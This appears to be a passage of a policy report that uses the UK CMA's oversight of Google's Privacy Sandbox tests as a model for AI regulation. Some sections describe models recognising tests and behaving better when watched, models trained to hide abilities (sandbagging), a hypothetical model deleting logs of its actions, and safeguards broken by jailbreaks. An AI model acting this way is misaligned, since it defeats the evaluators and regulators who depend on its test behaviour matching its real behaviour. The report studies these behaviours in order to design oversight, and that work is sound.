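The same California law requires the largest developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Summaries are due every three months unless a developer chooses another reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing. They are exempt from the state's public records law. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A similar exception might well have covered Microsoft's mistaken report of December 2011.

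The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, asks for more detail. For each model with systemic risk, a signatory gives the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable, generally by the time the model launches in the EU. It must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. The code also often calls for outside evaluation. But a report due at launch comes too late to influence how the developer uses the model internally before then.

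Anthropic publishes its own risk reports and, under its safety policy, is supposed to do so every three to six months. METR has published reviews of some of them, starting with a pilot report in October 2025 on the risk that a model might sabotage the company's work. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of the argument. It later found that the July 2026 models had plausibly crossed one of Anthropic's warning thresholds. A regulator would want such a specific objection on file, but METR can't require Anthropic to answer it by a certain date.

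| Arrangement | Interval | Who checks the company's account | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's commitments | Three months | ING, the CMA and the ICO, with help from rivals | Google's progress report; the CMA's report and list of concerns |
| California's law | Three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | The law requires no outside check of the summaries | Not the summaries |
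| EU code of practice | At launch, then at least every six months for the most capable models | The AI Office; outside evaluators in many cases | A summary, where necessary |
| Anthropic's risk reports | Three to six months | METR, for some reports | A public version of the report; METR's review |

None of the AI arrangements includes a public list of unresolved concerns with the developer's answers beside them. Such a list was the most useful part of the CMA's reports, and it would be fairly easy to copy. An AI version should give each concern a number, a status and a deadline, which the CMA's tables lacked. The regulator should update it whenever something changes, because at Google DeepMind's pace in the autumn of 2026, a developer would launch about seven models between quarterly reports.

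For the imaginary model that deleted the logs of its actions, the entry might read: "Concern 14, raised 20 April 2027. The model can remove records of what it has done. Answer due 27 April; deadline missed. Standstill extended to 5 June. Closed in late May after testers confirmed the fix." While the concern was open, the regulator might have to publish only the number, the dates and a general description, to avoid showing an attacker how to hide the model's actions. It could add the details once the developer had fixed the fault.

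## Agreeing the tests and reading the results

The concerns in the CMA's tables were mostly arguments about what Google's tools might do. Measuring how much money publishers and advertisers would lose required blocking cookies for a sample of real users. The commitments obliged Google to run such tests with the CMA's involvement. In the first half of 2024, Google and two dozen other organisations tested the tools on roughly a tenth of Chrome's traffic.

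### Three tools and four groups of browsers

Google and the CMA picked three tools whose effects they could measure: Topics, an interest tool; Protected Audience, an on-device auction; and Attribution Reporting, which told advertisers whether their adverts had led to conversions. Protected Audience was especially important for remarketing, or showing adverts to people who have already visited the advertiser's site.

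Agreeing the method took about a year. In November 2022 the CMA's *Quantitative testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (2022) set out draft experiments and invited comments. Firms broadly liked them but wanted clearer instructions, and they repeated that testing was slow and expensive. In June 2023, in *Quantitative testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox technologies* (2023), the CMA therefore encouraged each firm to run an experiment that suited its own business, and did not try to organise a single test for the whole industry. Chrome would pick groups of browsers at random and label them so everyone could test on the same people.

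| Group | Share of Chrome traffic | Third-party cookies | New tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookie group | 1% | Working | Working, but the CMA asked firms not to use them for buying or selling adverts |
| Label-only group | 7.5% | Working, but testers were supposed to ignore them | Working |
| Tools group | 0.75% | Blocked by Chrome | Working |
| No-tools group | 0.25% | Blocked by Chrome | Blocked by Chrome |

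The CMA wanted to know how the market would look without the Privacy Sandbox, but nobody could know, because someone might have invented a different replacement for cookies. It treated the cookie group and the no-tools group as the two extremes, and the real alternative would presumably have fallen between them.

The label-only group existed because it was quick to set up and large. Chrome began labelling browsers in November 2023 without changing how they worked. But a tester who ignored the cookies in this group might be bidding against a firm that was still reading them. If both want to reach people who have looked at hiking boots, the firm with cookies knows which browsers to bid for and wins the best ones, so the tester's results look worse than they would if nobody had cookies.

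From January 2024 Chrome solved this problem by blocking cookies itself in both the tools group and the no-tools group. The CMA said from the start that it would give these results more weight. The drawback was that the two groups together made up only 1% of traffic. Google worried that blocking cookies more widely would break some websites and impose costs on them.

In October 2023 the CMA added rules that firms should not let advertisers choose which group they appeared in, or write new software that moved budgets out of the tools group when that group performed badly. The new tools stayed enabled in the cookie group so that firms could measure conversions the same way in both groups. Firms could also count the same purchases in the cookie group twice, once with cookies and once with Attribution Reporting, to see how far the two counts differed.

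Everybody could see the labels marking the test groups, whereas patients in a drug trial usually don't know whether they are taking the drug or a placebo, because knowing might change how they behave. The CMA accepted that visible labels might change how firms bid. Google argued that hiding the groups was unrealistic because a missing cookie would reveal them.

Google and 24 other businesses submitted reports. According to the CMA's *Testing of Google's Privacy Sandbox proposals* (2025), 23 of the 24 supplied test results and the other sent engineering observations. The 24 included Criteo and Yahoo on the buying side, the ad exchange Index Exchange on the selling side, and publishers such as Axel Springer. A team of academics worked with one buying-side firm and one selling-side firm.

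### How much revenue fell

Ten testers on the selling side reported publishers' revenue per impression (one showing of one advert). All ten saw it fall when the new tools replaced cookies. The CMA put the median fall at 30%, with a range of about 20% to about 50%. In Google's own test, which ran from 29 January to 10 March 2024, revenue per impression fell 27% for publishers using Google Ad Manager and 15% for those using AdSense, its simpler service for selling ad space.

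Publishers also care about total revenue, which depends on how many adverts they sell. Google (2024) reported that Ad Manager publishers lost 34% of their automated advertising revenue when cookies were removed without a replacement, but 20% when the new tools were available. The tools recovered about 13 percentage points of revenue (the published figures are rounded), or roughly two-fifths of the loss.

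Total revenue and revenue per impression are easy to mix up. Google's announcement applies the 13 points to total revenue, but the CMA's summary sets them beside the 27% fall in revenue per impression. Adding the two figures would imply that revenue per impression would have fallen about 40% without the tools, and that the tools recovered roughly a third of that loss. Elsewhere in the same summary, however, the CMA calculated from Google's data that the tools recovered only around 11% of the loss per impression. On that basis, revenue per impression would have fallen about 30% without the tools and 27% with them, so the tools barely raised the price of an advert.

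Total revenue fell less than price because Ad Manager sold about 8% more impressions in the tools group than in the cookie group. A 27% lower price on 8% more sales gives a fall of about 21%, which is close to what Google reported. Some of the extra sales probably came from rival exchanges that were not ready to use the tools. If so, part of the apparent recovery was business moving to Google, and publishers as a whole would not have gained that revenue. The CMA noticed the shift but gave it little weight because few other firms had started testing when Google ran its experiment.

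Independent results support the less flattering reading. In *Can Privacy Technologies Replace Cookies?*, Gu, Johnson and Kobayashi (2025) studied more than 200 million impressions at over 5,000 publishers, all in the network of Raptive, an advertising management firm. Removing cookies cut revenue by 29.1%, and the tools recovered only 4.2% of that loss. AdExchanger's *No Shade, But Does Anyone Still Care About The Privacy Sandbox?* reported that the underlying prices were 29.1% lower without cookies and 27.9% lower with the tools. In a later version of the study, published in PNAS, the loss was about 35% worldwide and 66% in the European Union, according to Boston University's *Should You Accept Internet Cookies?*. The share recovered was still only about 4%. Index Exchange's prices were 36% lower without the tools and 33% lower with them, according to MediaPost's *33% Decline In CPMs Seen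 In Sandbox-Enabled Impressions*.

### What advertisers lost, and how Google described it

Advertisers spent 14% less through Display & Video 360, Google's buying tool for large advertisers, and 11% less through Google Ads. The CMA calculated that without the new tools, each drop would have been about 10 percentage points larger.

Google's *Results from our display ads experiment with the Privacy Sandbox APIs* (2024) presents the same falls as an 86% and an 89% "recovery", meaning the share of the original spending that remained. A reader could easily think the tools had repaired 86% of the damage, when they had repaired between two-fifths and half of it.

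Google also chose a favourable subset of campaigns for its figure on value for money. It reported 95% recovery in conversions per dollar on Display & Video 360 among campaigns aimed specifically at conversions. Across all campaigns on that platform, conversions per dollar fell 32%. Google published the wider result in its technical paper, but most readers of the announcement would not have looked for it there.

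| Measure | Change without cookies or tools | Change with the tools | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total publisher revenue, Ad Manager | −34% | −20% | About two-fifths |
| Total publisher revenue, AdSense | −21% | −18% | About a seventh |
| Advertiser spend, Display & Video 360 | About −24% | −14% | Two-fifths to half |
| Advertiser spend, Google Ads | About −21% | −11% | Nearly half |
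| Price per advert, Index Exchange | −36% | −33% | About 8% |
| Price per advert, Raptive's publishers | −29.1% | −27.9% | About 4% |

Remarketing suffered most, because it depends on recognising the same person again. Spending on Google's remarketing campaigns fell by about half. Three outside testers, some of them specialists in remarketing, saw advertiser spend fall by 42%, 60% and 67%. Topics added very little in most tests.

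Attribution Reporting often miscounted conversions. Google regarded an error of more than 20% in a campaign's conversions as very high. On two of the three Google products tested, over two-thirds of campaigns that counted purchases after a click had errors that large. For campaigns that counted purchases after someone saw an advert without clicking, the share was over 95%.

Google's own sites did better. Only 15% of Search campaigns and 25% of YouTube campaigns had errors above 20%. To protect confidential figures, the CMA published the resulting revenue losses as ranges, up to 10% for Search and between 10% and 20% for YouTube. Google can see a search for "hiking boots" without a cookie, and needs one mainly to learn whether that person later bought a pair elsewhere.

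Google objected that the tests on its own sites and those on other companies' sites were not naturally comparable, because they covered different tools and different kinds of campaign. The CMA replied that Google had never planned to use Topics or Protected Audience on its own sites, so each test reflected what would have happened there. That seems right, and the comparison gives some support to the CMA's original worry that Google would keep an advantage once cookies had gone. The support is stronger for Search than for YouTube, whose losses were within the range for advertising on other companies' sites.

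### Uneven participation

The tools could only work well if many firms used them. An auction with two bidders, for example, brings a lower price than one with ten, even if the auction software is excellent. But few firms wanted to spend money on tools that did not yet work well. Johnson, one of the academics who studied the experiment, called this a "chicken and egg" problem in a presentation of the results.

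*Longitudinal Adoption and Deprecation of the Privacy Sandbox Web APIs* (2026) recounts that Calderonio and colleagues crawled 70,000 popular websites in mid-2023 and found that Google ran most of the Protected Audience auctions. In 2024, Google's *Learnings from Privacy Sandbox Testing* acknowledged that a selling platform might have connected to only a few buying platforms during the tests. According to Digiday, some publishers thought testing was not worth their time when only 1% of Chrome impressions had lost their cookies.

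Even the firms that took part were beginners. Paul Bannister of Raptive said in Marketing Brew's *Google's Privacy Sandbox isn't ready for prime time* (2024) that everyone was "at a kindergarten level again". Johnson argued in AdExchanger's *PAAPI Could Be As Effective For Retargeting As Third-Party Cookies, Study Finds* that if Google had removed cookies for good, more firms would have joined and learned, and publishers' losses would probably have shrunk. Johnson added that if nobody uses the tools, their measured effect will be zero.

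### Leaking cookies, lost labels and moving budgets

Cookie data affected the results even in the groups where Chrome had blocked cookies. Some sellers identified people by other means and put the cookie's information back into the auction. Bidding software also still used what it had learned from years of cookie data, because the test groups were too small to train new software from scratch. Both made the loss of cookies look less harmful than it was. In the label-only group, the loss looked more harmful than it was, because testers were competing with firms that still had cookies.

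Missing labels may have been a more serious fault. Buying firms relied on selling firms to pass on Chrome's labels, but many sellers didn't. Criteo found that 45% of the spending in its label-only data had no label. Labels went missing more often in the cookie group than in the tools group, and the CMA reported Criteo's estimate that this could inflate publishers' apparent revenue in the tools group by around 50%.

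Suppose the true takings are £100 in the cookie group and £60 in the tools group, a loss of 40%. If a third of the cookie group's spending loses its labels, the buying firm records only £67 for that group, and the loss appears to be 10%.

Slow loading caused a similar distortion. In three buying firms' tests, Protected Audience made adverts take 19% to about 200% longer to load. Some people left the page before the advert appeared, and those impressions dropped out of the average. Gu, Johnson and Kobayashi corrected for this. The CMA noted that without the correction, their estimate of what the tools recovered would have been much closer to Google's.

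Budgets could also move to the roughly 99% of Chrome where cookies still worked, which exaggerated the loss, as it probably had in Google's 2019 experiment. Some testers prevented this by keeping spending equal across groups. But in practice some advertisers would have moved money from newspapers' sites to Search, which a test with fixed spending cannot show. The CMA thought that adjusting for these shifts and not adjusting were both reasonable, and said that removing all the bias would have required a much more invasive experiment.

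### Why the CMA called it a snapshot

The CMA gave some reports more weight than others rather than averaging them. On the buying side, it relied most on Google, Criteo and the academics, partly because Criteo and the academics had found ways around the missing labels. It treated the selling firms more equally because their methods were similar. Where a tester had held spending fixed, the CMA ignored that tester's spending figures and looked at other measures. It could work out the direction of only some biases, and it described the results as a whole as "indicative".

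It also described them as a "snapshot" of tools that were still changing. Google had already improved the tools by the time the CMA published its summary in June 2025. More firms might have adopted them, and publishers might have turned to other ways of identifying readers or to adverts matched to the page. On the other hand, more participants could have made the slow auctions even slower. The direction of the result is about as certain as this kind of evidence allows, since ten sellers all saw revenue per impression fall. The 30% figure is much less reliable as a forecast, and the long-run loss would probably have been smaller.

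In its guidance for the experiment, the CMA asked for nine kinds of measurement, from revenue per impression to loading time, but did not say how large a loss would be acceptable. Test results were to be one source of evidence among several. Even a perfect experiment would therefore have left Google and the CMA to argue about whether a 30% loss was too much.

### Who tests AI models in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute designs its own tests and runs them with its own staff, but depends on developers for access to their models. It sometimes gets a model before launch, and sometimes a version without the usual safeguards, which helps it distinguish what a model can do from what its safeguards allow. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 models.

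In April 2026 the institute published results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. It also completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had finished the attack, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. But the simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

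In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, also tests models by agreement with developers. In May 2026 it said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Most of those results are not public. Its most detailed published reports cover Chinese models that anyone can download, so it needs no permission to test them. In September 2025 it reported that when testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models it tested.

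Independent evaluators fill some of the gaps. Besides its embedded work, METR estimates the task length at which a model fails half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do the task. In February 2026 it put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a margin of error running from 6 to 98 hours. The range was so wide because the model could already do nearly all of METR's hard tasks. Chrome's testers, by contrast, had a clear measure but too little traffic to measure.

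| Tester | Who chooses the tests | Who runs them | Access | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome experiment, 2024 | Google and the CMA set the framework; each firm chose its measures | Google and 23 others | Shared groups of live browsers | Google's results, some firms' reports and the CMA's summary |
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute | Its own staff | By agreement, sometimes before launch or without safeguards | Selected results |
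| CAISI | CAISI | Its own staff and partner agencies | By agreement; none needed for downloadable models | Few results for unreleased models; detailed reports on some Chinese ones |
| METR and other independent evaluators | The evaluator, within terms the company accepts | The evaluator | Varies from public models to internal ones | Reports, sometimes with redactions |

All these testers are capable, but their results are hard to combine. In the Chrome experiment, Index Exchange and Google measured the same thing on the same groups of browsers, so an outsider could compare their figures and ask why they differed. Scores from the UK institute and METR refer to different tasks, and often to different versions of a model with different amounts of computing time, so nobody can average them or use one to check the other.

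The two governments came closer to a shared test in November 2024, when the UK institute and CAISI's predecessor examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launch, compared it with earlier models and published a joint report. The American testers could get past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. An AI regulator could build on this by giving at least two evaluators the same version of a model, the same tasks and the same computing budget. This would cost more than a single test, but in the Privacy Sandbox case only the second set of results showed how much Google's figures depended on its choice of measure.

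### A baseline for harm

Chrome's testers used the cookie group as their baseline, but nobody has agreed on a baseline for dangerous uses of AI. A model that explains how to grow a virus should be judged mainly by how much further a would-be attacker gets with it than they would have with a library or an older model.

In the summer of 2025 the research group Active Site ran an experiment in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. One randomly chosen group could use AI models as well as the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Four people in the AI group (about 5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

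This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into virologists, but weak evidence that they made no difference. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and the researchers could not rule out that AI more than doubled the chance of success at a typical task. By the time Active Site published its findings in early 2026, developers had already launched stronger models. A trial that takes eight weeks in a laboratory and several months to analyse cannot keep up with a company that launches a model every fortnight.

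The CMA's approach to comparison groups would still help. A trial could compare people with only the internet, people who also have last year's best model, and people with the new one. Comparing the new model's group with the internet group would show how much AI as a whole has added. Comparing it with the group using last year's model would show how much the new launch adds, which a developer deciding whether to launch tends to emphasise.

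A regulator should insist on a baseline with a fixed date, because a developer that compares each model only with the previous one can pass every test while the danger grows. For example, six launches that each raise a novice's chance of success by 10% would together raise it by 77%.

### Failures too rare to count

An average describes publishers' revenue well because the revenue arrives in millions of small amounts, but it is little use for measuring the worst outcomes from AI, which might happen only once. Chrome's testers had a mild version of this problem with conversions, which were so rare that some small firms could not tell whether the tools had raised or lowered them. They could have solved it with more traffic, but collecting more data on the worst AI outcomes would mean letting a model do real damage, such as attacking power grids.

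Testers therefore count smaller failures in safe settings, but ruling out rare failures takes many runs. If a model fails with probability *p* on each run, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*, so after 3,000 runs without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that the model fails less than once in 1,000 runs. If customers give the model a million tasks a day, it could still fail up to 1,000 times a day. Lowering that limit to one failure a day would take about three million clean runs, and the result would hold only if the test tasks resembled the real ones.

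Attackers make it worse because they look for the one request in 10,000 that gets through and then repeat it, rather than sending requests at random. For safeguards, it makes more sense to measure how much work an expert needs to get past them. The UK institute's December 2025 trends report gives this measure for two models launched six months apart. The institute's experts took about ten minutes to break the safeguards against biological misuse on the earlier model, and more than seven hours on the later one. They eventually broke the safeguards on every system they tested.

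The number of hours a safeguard survives testing is a useful measure because a regulator can write it into an agreement and check it again after each change. But it depends on the testers' skill. A safeguard that survives 40 hours with mediocre testers may be worse than one that survives ten with excellent ones, so the agreement would also need to cover who does the testing.

### Models that recognise a test

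Advertising firms could see Chrome's labels and might have bid differently because of them, but the tools they were testing, such as the Protected Audience auction, worked the same way whether or not anyone was measuring them. An AI model, by contrast, may notice that it is being tested and change its behaviour.

In September 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had said it suspected a test in about 13% of one set of test conversations. When researchers weakened the internal patterns associated with that suspicion, the model behaved worse in some tests, so its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising that it was being tested. This matters even if the model has no hidden plan, because it may simply have learned in training to behave carefully when a situation looks artificial.

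A model might also do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities. In a 2025 study by researchers at the UK institute and the safety organisation FAR.AI, one team trained models to hide what they could do, and another team tried to pick them out but could not do so reliably. A little extra training on correct answers did bring out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes also improved models that had not been trained to hide anything, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding something. This matters less to a regulator that only needs to know what the model can do, and such a regulator has good reason to ask for access that includes further training.

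Google also compared how people browsed in the different groups of its experiment, for instance how many pages they loaded, and found no general sign that being in the experiment had changed their behaviour. An AI developer could likewise compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary work. If the model asks for permission before deleting files in 99% of tests but only 90% of real jobs, the tests are too easy to recognise. There are few real jobs to examine before internal use begins, but the 100 named people allowed to use a model during the standstill could supply some.

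### Settling the test plan in advance

An agreement on AI tests should cover more than the CMA's guidance did. Under the draft clauses, the developer and the regulator agree minimum results before training ends. By then they should also settle which version of the model the evaluators will test, how much computing time the evaluators may use, and what they will compare the model with. Otherwise a developer with a disappointing score can later choose a measure that makes the model look better, much as Google's announcement featured the campaigns that had held up best.

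The tasks are an exception. The CMA could publish its whole method because nobody could train a browser to pass. But an AI developer that knows the tasks might train its model on them, perhaps by accident, and the model would then score well without being any safer. The regulator should publish the kinds of test and the pass marks, but keep the tasks secret and change them over time.

The plan should also favour tests that don't depend on the model's good behaviour. Suppose testers give 2,000 programming jobs to the imaginary model that deleted its logs, and it deletes its logs in six of them. The developer could retrain it until it deletes no logs in another 2,000 jobs. By the same arithmetic as before, it might still delete them in up to 1.5 jobs per 1,000, and it might only have learned to recognise the test jobs. If the developer instead moves the logs to a system the model cannot reach,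 the testers can instruct the model to delete them, give it every password it would normally have, and see whether the logs survive. If they do, it matters much less whether the model detected that it was in a test.

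## What the oversight costs and the skills it needs

It would be expensive to give every model to two sets of evaluators, place a monitor inside the company and keep a public list of concerns, and most of the money would go to paying people. The Google case is only a rough guide to the amount, because the CMA, Google, the ICO and the advertising firms each bore part of the cost and none of them seems to have published a total.

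### What each side spent on the Google case

In June 2021 a CMA director, Simeon Thornton, called the oversight "a substantial investment" that included data scientists, according to Digiday's *Google may have to play nice in W3C-hosted Privacy Sandbox*. The CMA does not appear to have put a figure on it. The nearest comparison is a 22-month investigation into cloud computing, which cost £4.6 million according to *Cloud-services market probe cost UK antitrust watchdog £4.6m* (Menon, 2025), based on an information request. At that rate, about £2.5 million a year, the 44 months of the Google commitments would have cost about £9 million.

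The true figure was probably lower, because the cloud team had to investigate a whole industry and reach a decision by a legal deadline. Even £2.5 million a year is only about 2% of the CMA's average annual costs, which it put at £133.6 million over the three financial years to 2025-26.

Google paid ING and, through it, S-RM, but their fees do not seem to be public. Google probably spent more on the time its own staff put into records, training and reports. It also offered some advertising technology firms grants towards the cost of testing, without making the amounts widely known. The grants dealt with a reasonable complaint, since Google's competitors were paying to test products they hadn't asked for. But they also gave the firms that accepted them some reason to soften their criticism of Google's tools.

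The ICO contributed mainly its specialists' time. It confirmed their role in reply to an information request (ICO, 2024) but doesn't seem to have counted their hours separately.

The advertising firms' costs are the hardest to estimate. Besides testing, they answered consultations and read the quarterly reports. As AdExchanger's *The CMA Wants To Wash Its Hands Of The Privacy Sandbox* put it, "a lot of people were writing a lot of reports". If each of the 24 outside businesses in the 2024 experiment had used three engineers for six months, at £150,000 a year per engineer, they would have spent £5.4 million in total, probably more than the CMA spent on the case in two years. These inputs are invented, but they illustrate how easily a regulator's budget can understate the cost of oversight. The firms also got little lasting use from the work, because Google retired the main tools in October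 2025.

### How the CMA built its team

The CMA could question Chrome's engineers partly because it had started hiring technologists before it had a case against Google. In 2018 it recruited Stefan Hunt to lead a new data unit similar to the one he had founded at the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, according to the CMA's announcement of his appointment. The unit hired 15 data scientists in its first six months, some with commercial experience (CMA, 2019). By October 2019 it had 20 data scientists and engineers, according to the CMA's *Tech insights and agile working in the DaTA Unit* (2019).

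By June 2022 the unit had almost 50 people, including behavioural scientists and specialists in digital forensics. Hunt (2022), in *The technology-led transformation of competition and consumer agencies*, reported that three of the unit's staff were working inside the Privacy Sandbox team. They attended the important meetings, explained the technology to colleagues and worked with economists on the tests. Hunt thought they had made the case much faster and more robust. He was hardly neutral about his own unit, but lawyers and economists probably could not have examined an on-device auction without its help.

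When the CMA began its study of online advertising in 2019, the unit already had a data engineer who knew something about tracking. She proposed tracking as a new line of inquiry and wrote *Appendix G*, which explains how cookies work. The CMA learned of Google's plan through the same study. A regulator that had waited for a formal case before hiring would have started at least a year later.

The CMA relied on outsiders for some of the expertise it needed. The ICO provided privacy expertise, and firms that took part in the auctions explained how they work in practice. Google paid for S-RM to provide knowledge of internal data systems.

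The CMA also buys in skills for its other work. Its spending records for February 2025 include £33,000 for an economist on secondment from the consultancy Frontier Economics and about £48,000 for behavioural research. Neither payment has a known link to the Google case, but they give an idea of what it costs to fill a skills gap temporarily.

| Skill in the Google case | How the CMA got it | Nearest equivalent for AI |
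|---|---|---|
| Browser engineering | Its own technologists, engineers at affected firms, and S-RM | Training and running large models |
| Auction economics | Its own economists, with help from buyers and sellers | Knowledge of hacking and biology, to judge what a model adds |
| Experiment design | Economists and technologists working together | Tests that a model cannot easily recognise or prepare for |
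| Privacy law | The ICO | Safety, data protection and export law |
| Data science | Its own data unit | Searching transcripts and access logs for signs of trouble |

An AI regulator would have to hire more people with these skills, because competitors and customers have less reason to contribute their expertise. It could save some work by sharing software. Hunt pointed out that copying code costs almost nothing, so agencies with similar problems can use the same tools. This already happens in AI, where the UK's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, a program for running tests on models, and METR (2026) advertised for an engineer to manage its own Inspect system.

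### Why METR cannot hire enough people

The AI Security Institute, the largest of the public testers, had about £66 million for 2025-26 and more than 100 technical staff. It adds an allowance to ordinary civil service salaries, and its technical jobs paid roughly £65,000 to £145,000 in 2025.

CAISI, its American counterpart, has had much less. Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024. The ordinary federal pay scale is capped at just under $200,000. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them work on matters other than the safety of frontier models. It hires some specialists as contract staff on the EU's fixed pay scales and contracts out other work. In 2025 it sought outside help with evaluating dangerous abilities, under contracts worth about €9 million. METR also gives it technical assistance.

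METR advertises researcher jobs with a base salary of $285,548 to $503,116, and considerably more for exceptional candidates. The lowest figure is over 40% above the top of the federal pay scale. *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026) reports that a specialist in investigating AI incidents could earn up to $578,583.

Even so, METR has only 35 staff. Beth Barnes, who founded it after leaving OpenAI in 2022, wanted a team many times larger. She told Business Insider in the summer of 2026 that METR could raise the money it needed but was limited by the supply of talent. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 summarised the interview under the headline *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), which describes an industry that can't hire even at $500,000 a year.

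AI companies offer shares as well as salary, and for an engineer who joins a fast-growing developer, the shares may be worth more than the salary. METR is a nonprofit and has no shares to give. On its *Careers* page, it describes its base pay as competitive with that of the top AI companies and offers a pension match of up to 8% of salary.

The shortage could soon get worse. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires outside auditors to check whether AI companies keep their own promises. Massachusetts is considering yearly compliance audits, with a separate evaluation of catastrophic risk about every four months. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reported that too few people have the skills to staff such a system. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told her that "the AI universe is a very small one".

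The small pool also creates conflicts of interest. *The Auditor* (thesythesis.ai) argues that checking a frontier model takes the same skills as building one, so every qualified examiner either came from an AI company or could work at one. A regulator could ban its staff from joining a developer for two years after they leave, but that would make the jobs even harder to fill. The regulator would probably have to pay former staff for part of those two years.

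This argument is strongest for evaluating models. Checking whether more than 100 people used a model, or whether the company kept its logs, is closer to ordinary security auditing, and a bank managed a similar task at Google. If the regulator gives that work to auditors, it can save its few model experts for questions only they can answer. METR's recent hiring is also somewhat encouraging, because it mainly wants people who can run and improve its existing evaluations, and experienced software engineers can learn to do that faster than they can learn to invent new ones.

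AI can do some of the work too. When METR investigated the OpenAI incident involving Hugging Face, it used an OpenAI model to help with the analysis. But the model had taken part in the incident, and METR acknowledged that its method would not have protected against deception by the model. A regulator could use a model from another developer, though people would still need to check its conclusions.

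### A yearly budget for five developers

The following estimate is for a regulator that oversees five frontier developers and has its own staff inside each. It is in dollars because the best pay data come from METR.

The low case assumes six embedded staff per developer, because METR has six people at Anthropic, as EconoTimes reported, and Apollo Research has six at OpenAI. The high case assumes two teams of six, because at Google DeepMind's recent pace a regulator would have about two assessments of one developer's models open at a time. METR's job advert *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* describes investigations lasting up to several weeks by two to five people, too few for continuous oversight.

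The low case for pay uses the bottom of METR's salary range for researchers and adds an assumed 30% for pensions, insurance, payroll taxes and office costs, which gives about $370,000 per person. The high case uses the top of the range and adds an assumed 50%, which gives about $750,000.

A central team has to negotiate with the developers, write the reports, design the tests and take legal action. The CMA's data unit, which had 15 people after six months and about 50 three years later, is a rough guide to the team's size. The estimate uses the same pay for everyone, which makes it somewhat too high because many lawyers and administrators would cost less than a model expert.

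*Computing.* METR's investigation at OpenAI used about $400,000 of computing credits, according to Ottenheimer. The low case includes that amount for one full assessment per developer every three months, and the high case includes it for one every month.

*Clearance and security.* A thorough background investigation costs the American government several thousand dollars, so clearing the whole staff would cost less than $1 million. The wait for clearances could be a bigger problem than their cost. Secure rooms, equipment and security staff would cost more, and the figures of $2 million and $10 million are guesses.

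The regulator couldn't safely skimp on security. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and probed its systems in May. Ottenheimer put the loss from the stolen key at roughly $600,000 in credits over three weeks. METR believed nobody had reached sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security. A regulator with access to five companies' unreleased models would be a much more attractive target.

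| Item | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded staff | 30 people: $11.1 million | 60 people: $45 million |
| Central team | 15 people: $5.6 million | 50 people: $37.5 million |
| Computing | 20 assessments: $8 million | 60 assessments: $24 million |
| Clearance and security | $2 million | $10 million |
| Total | About $27 million | About $117 million |

The number of staff affects the cost most. Raising it from 45 to 110, with everything else as in the low case, adds about $24 million. Raising pay to the high figure adds $17 million, and monthly assessments add $16 million. Security adds $8 million.

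Staff are also the hardest resource to obtain with money. Even the low case needs 45 people, ten more than METR employs, and perhaps two-thirds of them would need the skills METR is struggling to find. A regulator that received $117 million tomorrow would probably spend well below its budget for the first year or two. It would do better to start by overseeing two developers and add the others as it hired. Representative Sara Jacobs, who is working on a bill with Representative Don Beyer, told Irwin that the bill would have the government do some of the auditing while private auditors build up their capacity.

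The total is within the range that governments already consider. The Great American AI Act would provide $100 million a year for a system of licensed auditors, according to thesythesis.ai. The estimate leaves out what developers would spend on their own records and what they would lose by waiting to use their models. Those costs could easily exceed the regulator's budget, as advertising firms' costs may have in the Google case.

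### Who should pay

Google paid its monitor directly. Under this arrangement, the company whose conduct creates the need for oversight bears the cost, and legislatures don't have to fund the monitor. Funding also grows with the work, since a company with more models to inspect pays more. The drawback is the risk of capture, because a firm that depends on monitoring work wants the next company to hire it.

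Donations avoid this problem only in part. METR's donors pay its salaries, but AI companies give it free access to their models. Ottenheimer objected that OpenAI had donated the $400,000 of credits for METR's investigation of OpenAI. An evaluator that couldn't afford to buy such credits would have to consider whether its next report might end the donations. Donors can also lose interest, and they have their own opinions about AI.

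A levy legally requires every frontier developer to pay into a fund, and the regulator decides how to spend the money. A company that dislikes a finding cannot cut its payment. The ICO already funds most of its data protection work through a yearly fee on organisations that handle personal data. The Financial Conduct Authority also gets its funding from fees on the firms it regulates.

However, a levy on five companies would be a less secure source of funding than a levy on thousands. If one developer left the country or stopped building frontier models, the regulator might lose a fifth of the money, so it would have a financial interest in keeping all five. The companies could also lobby together to keep the levy low.

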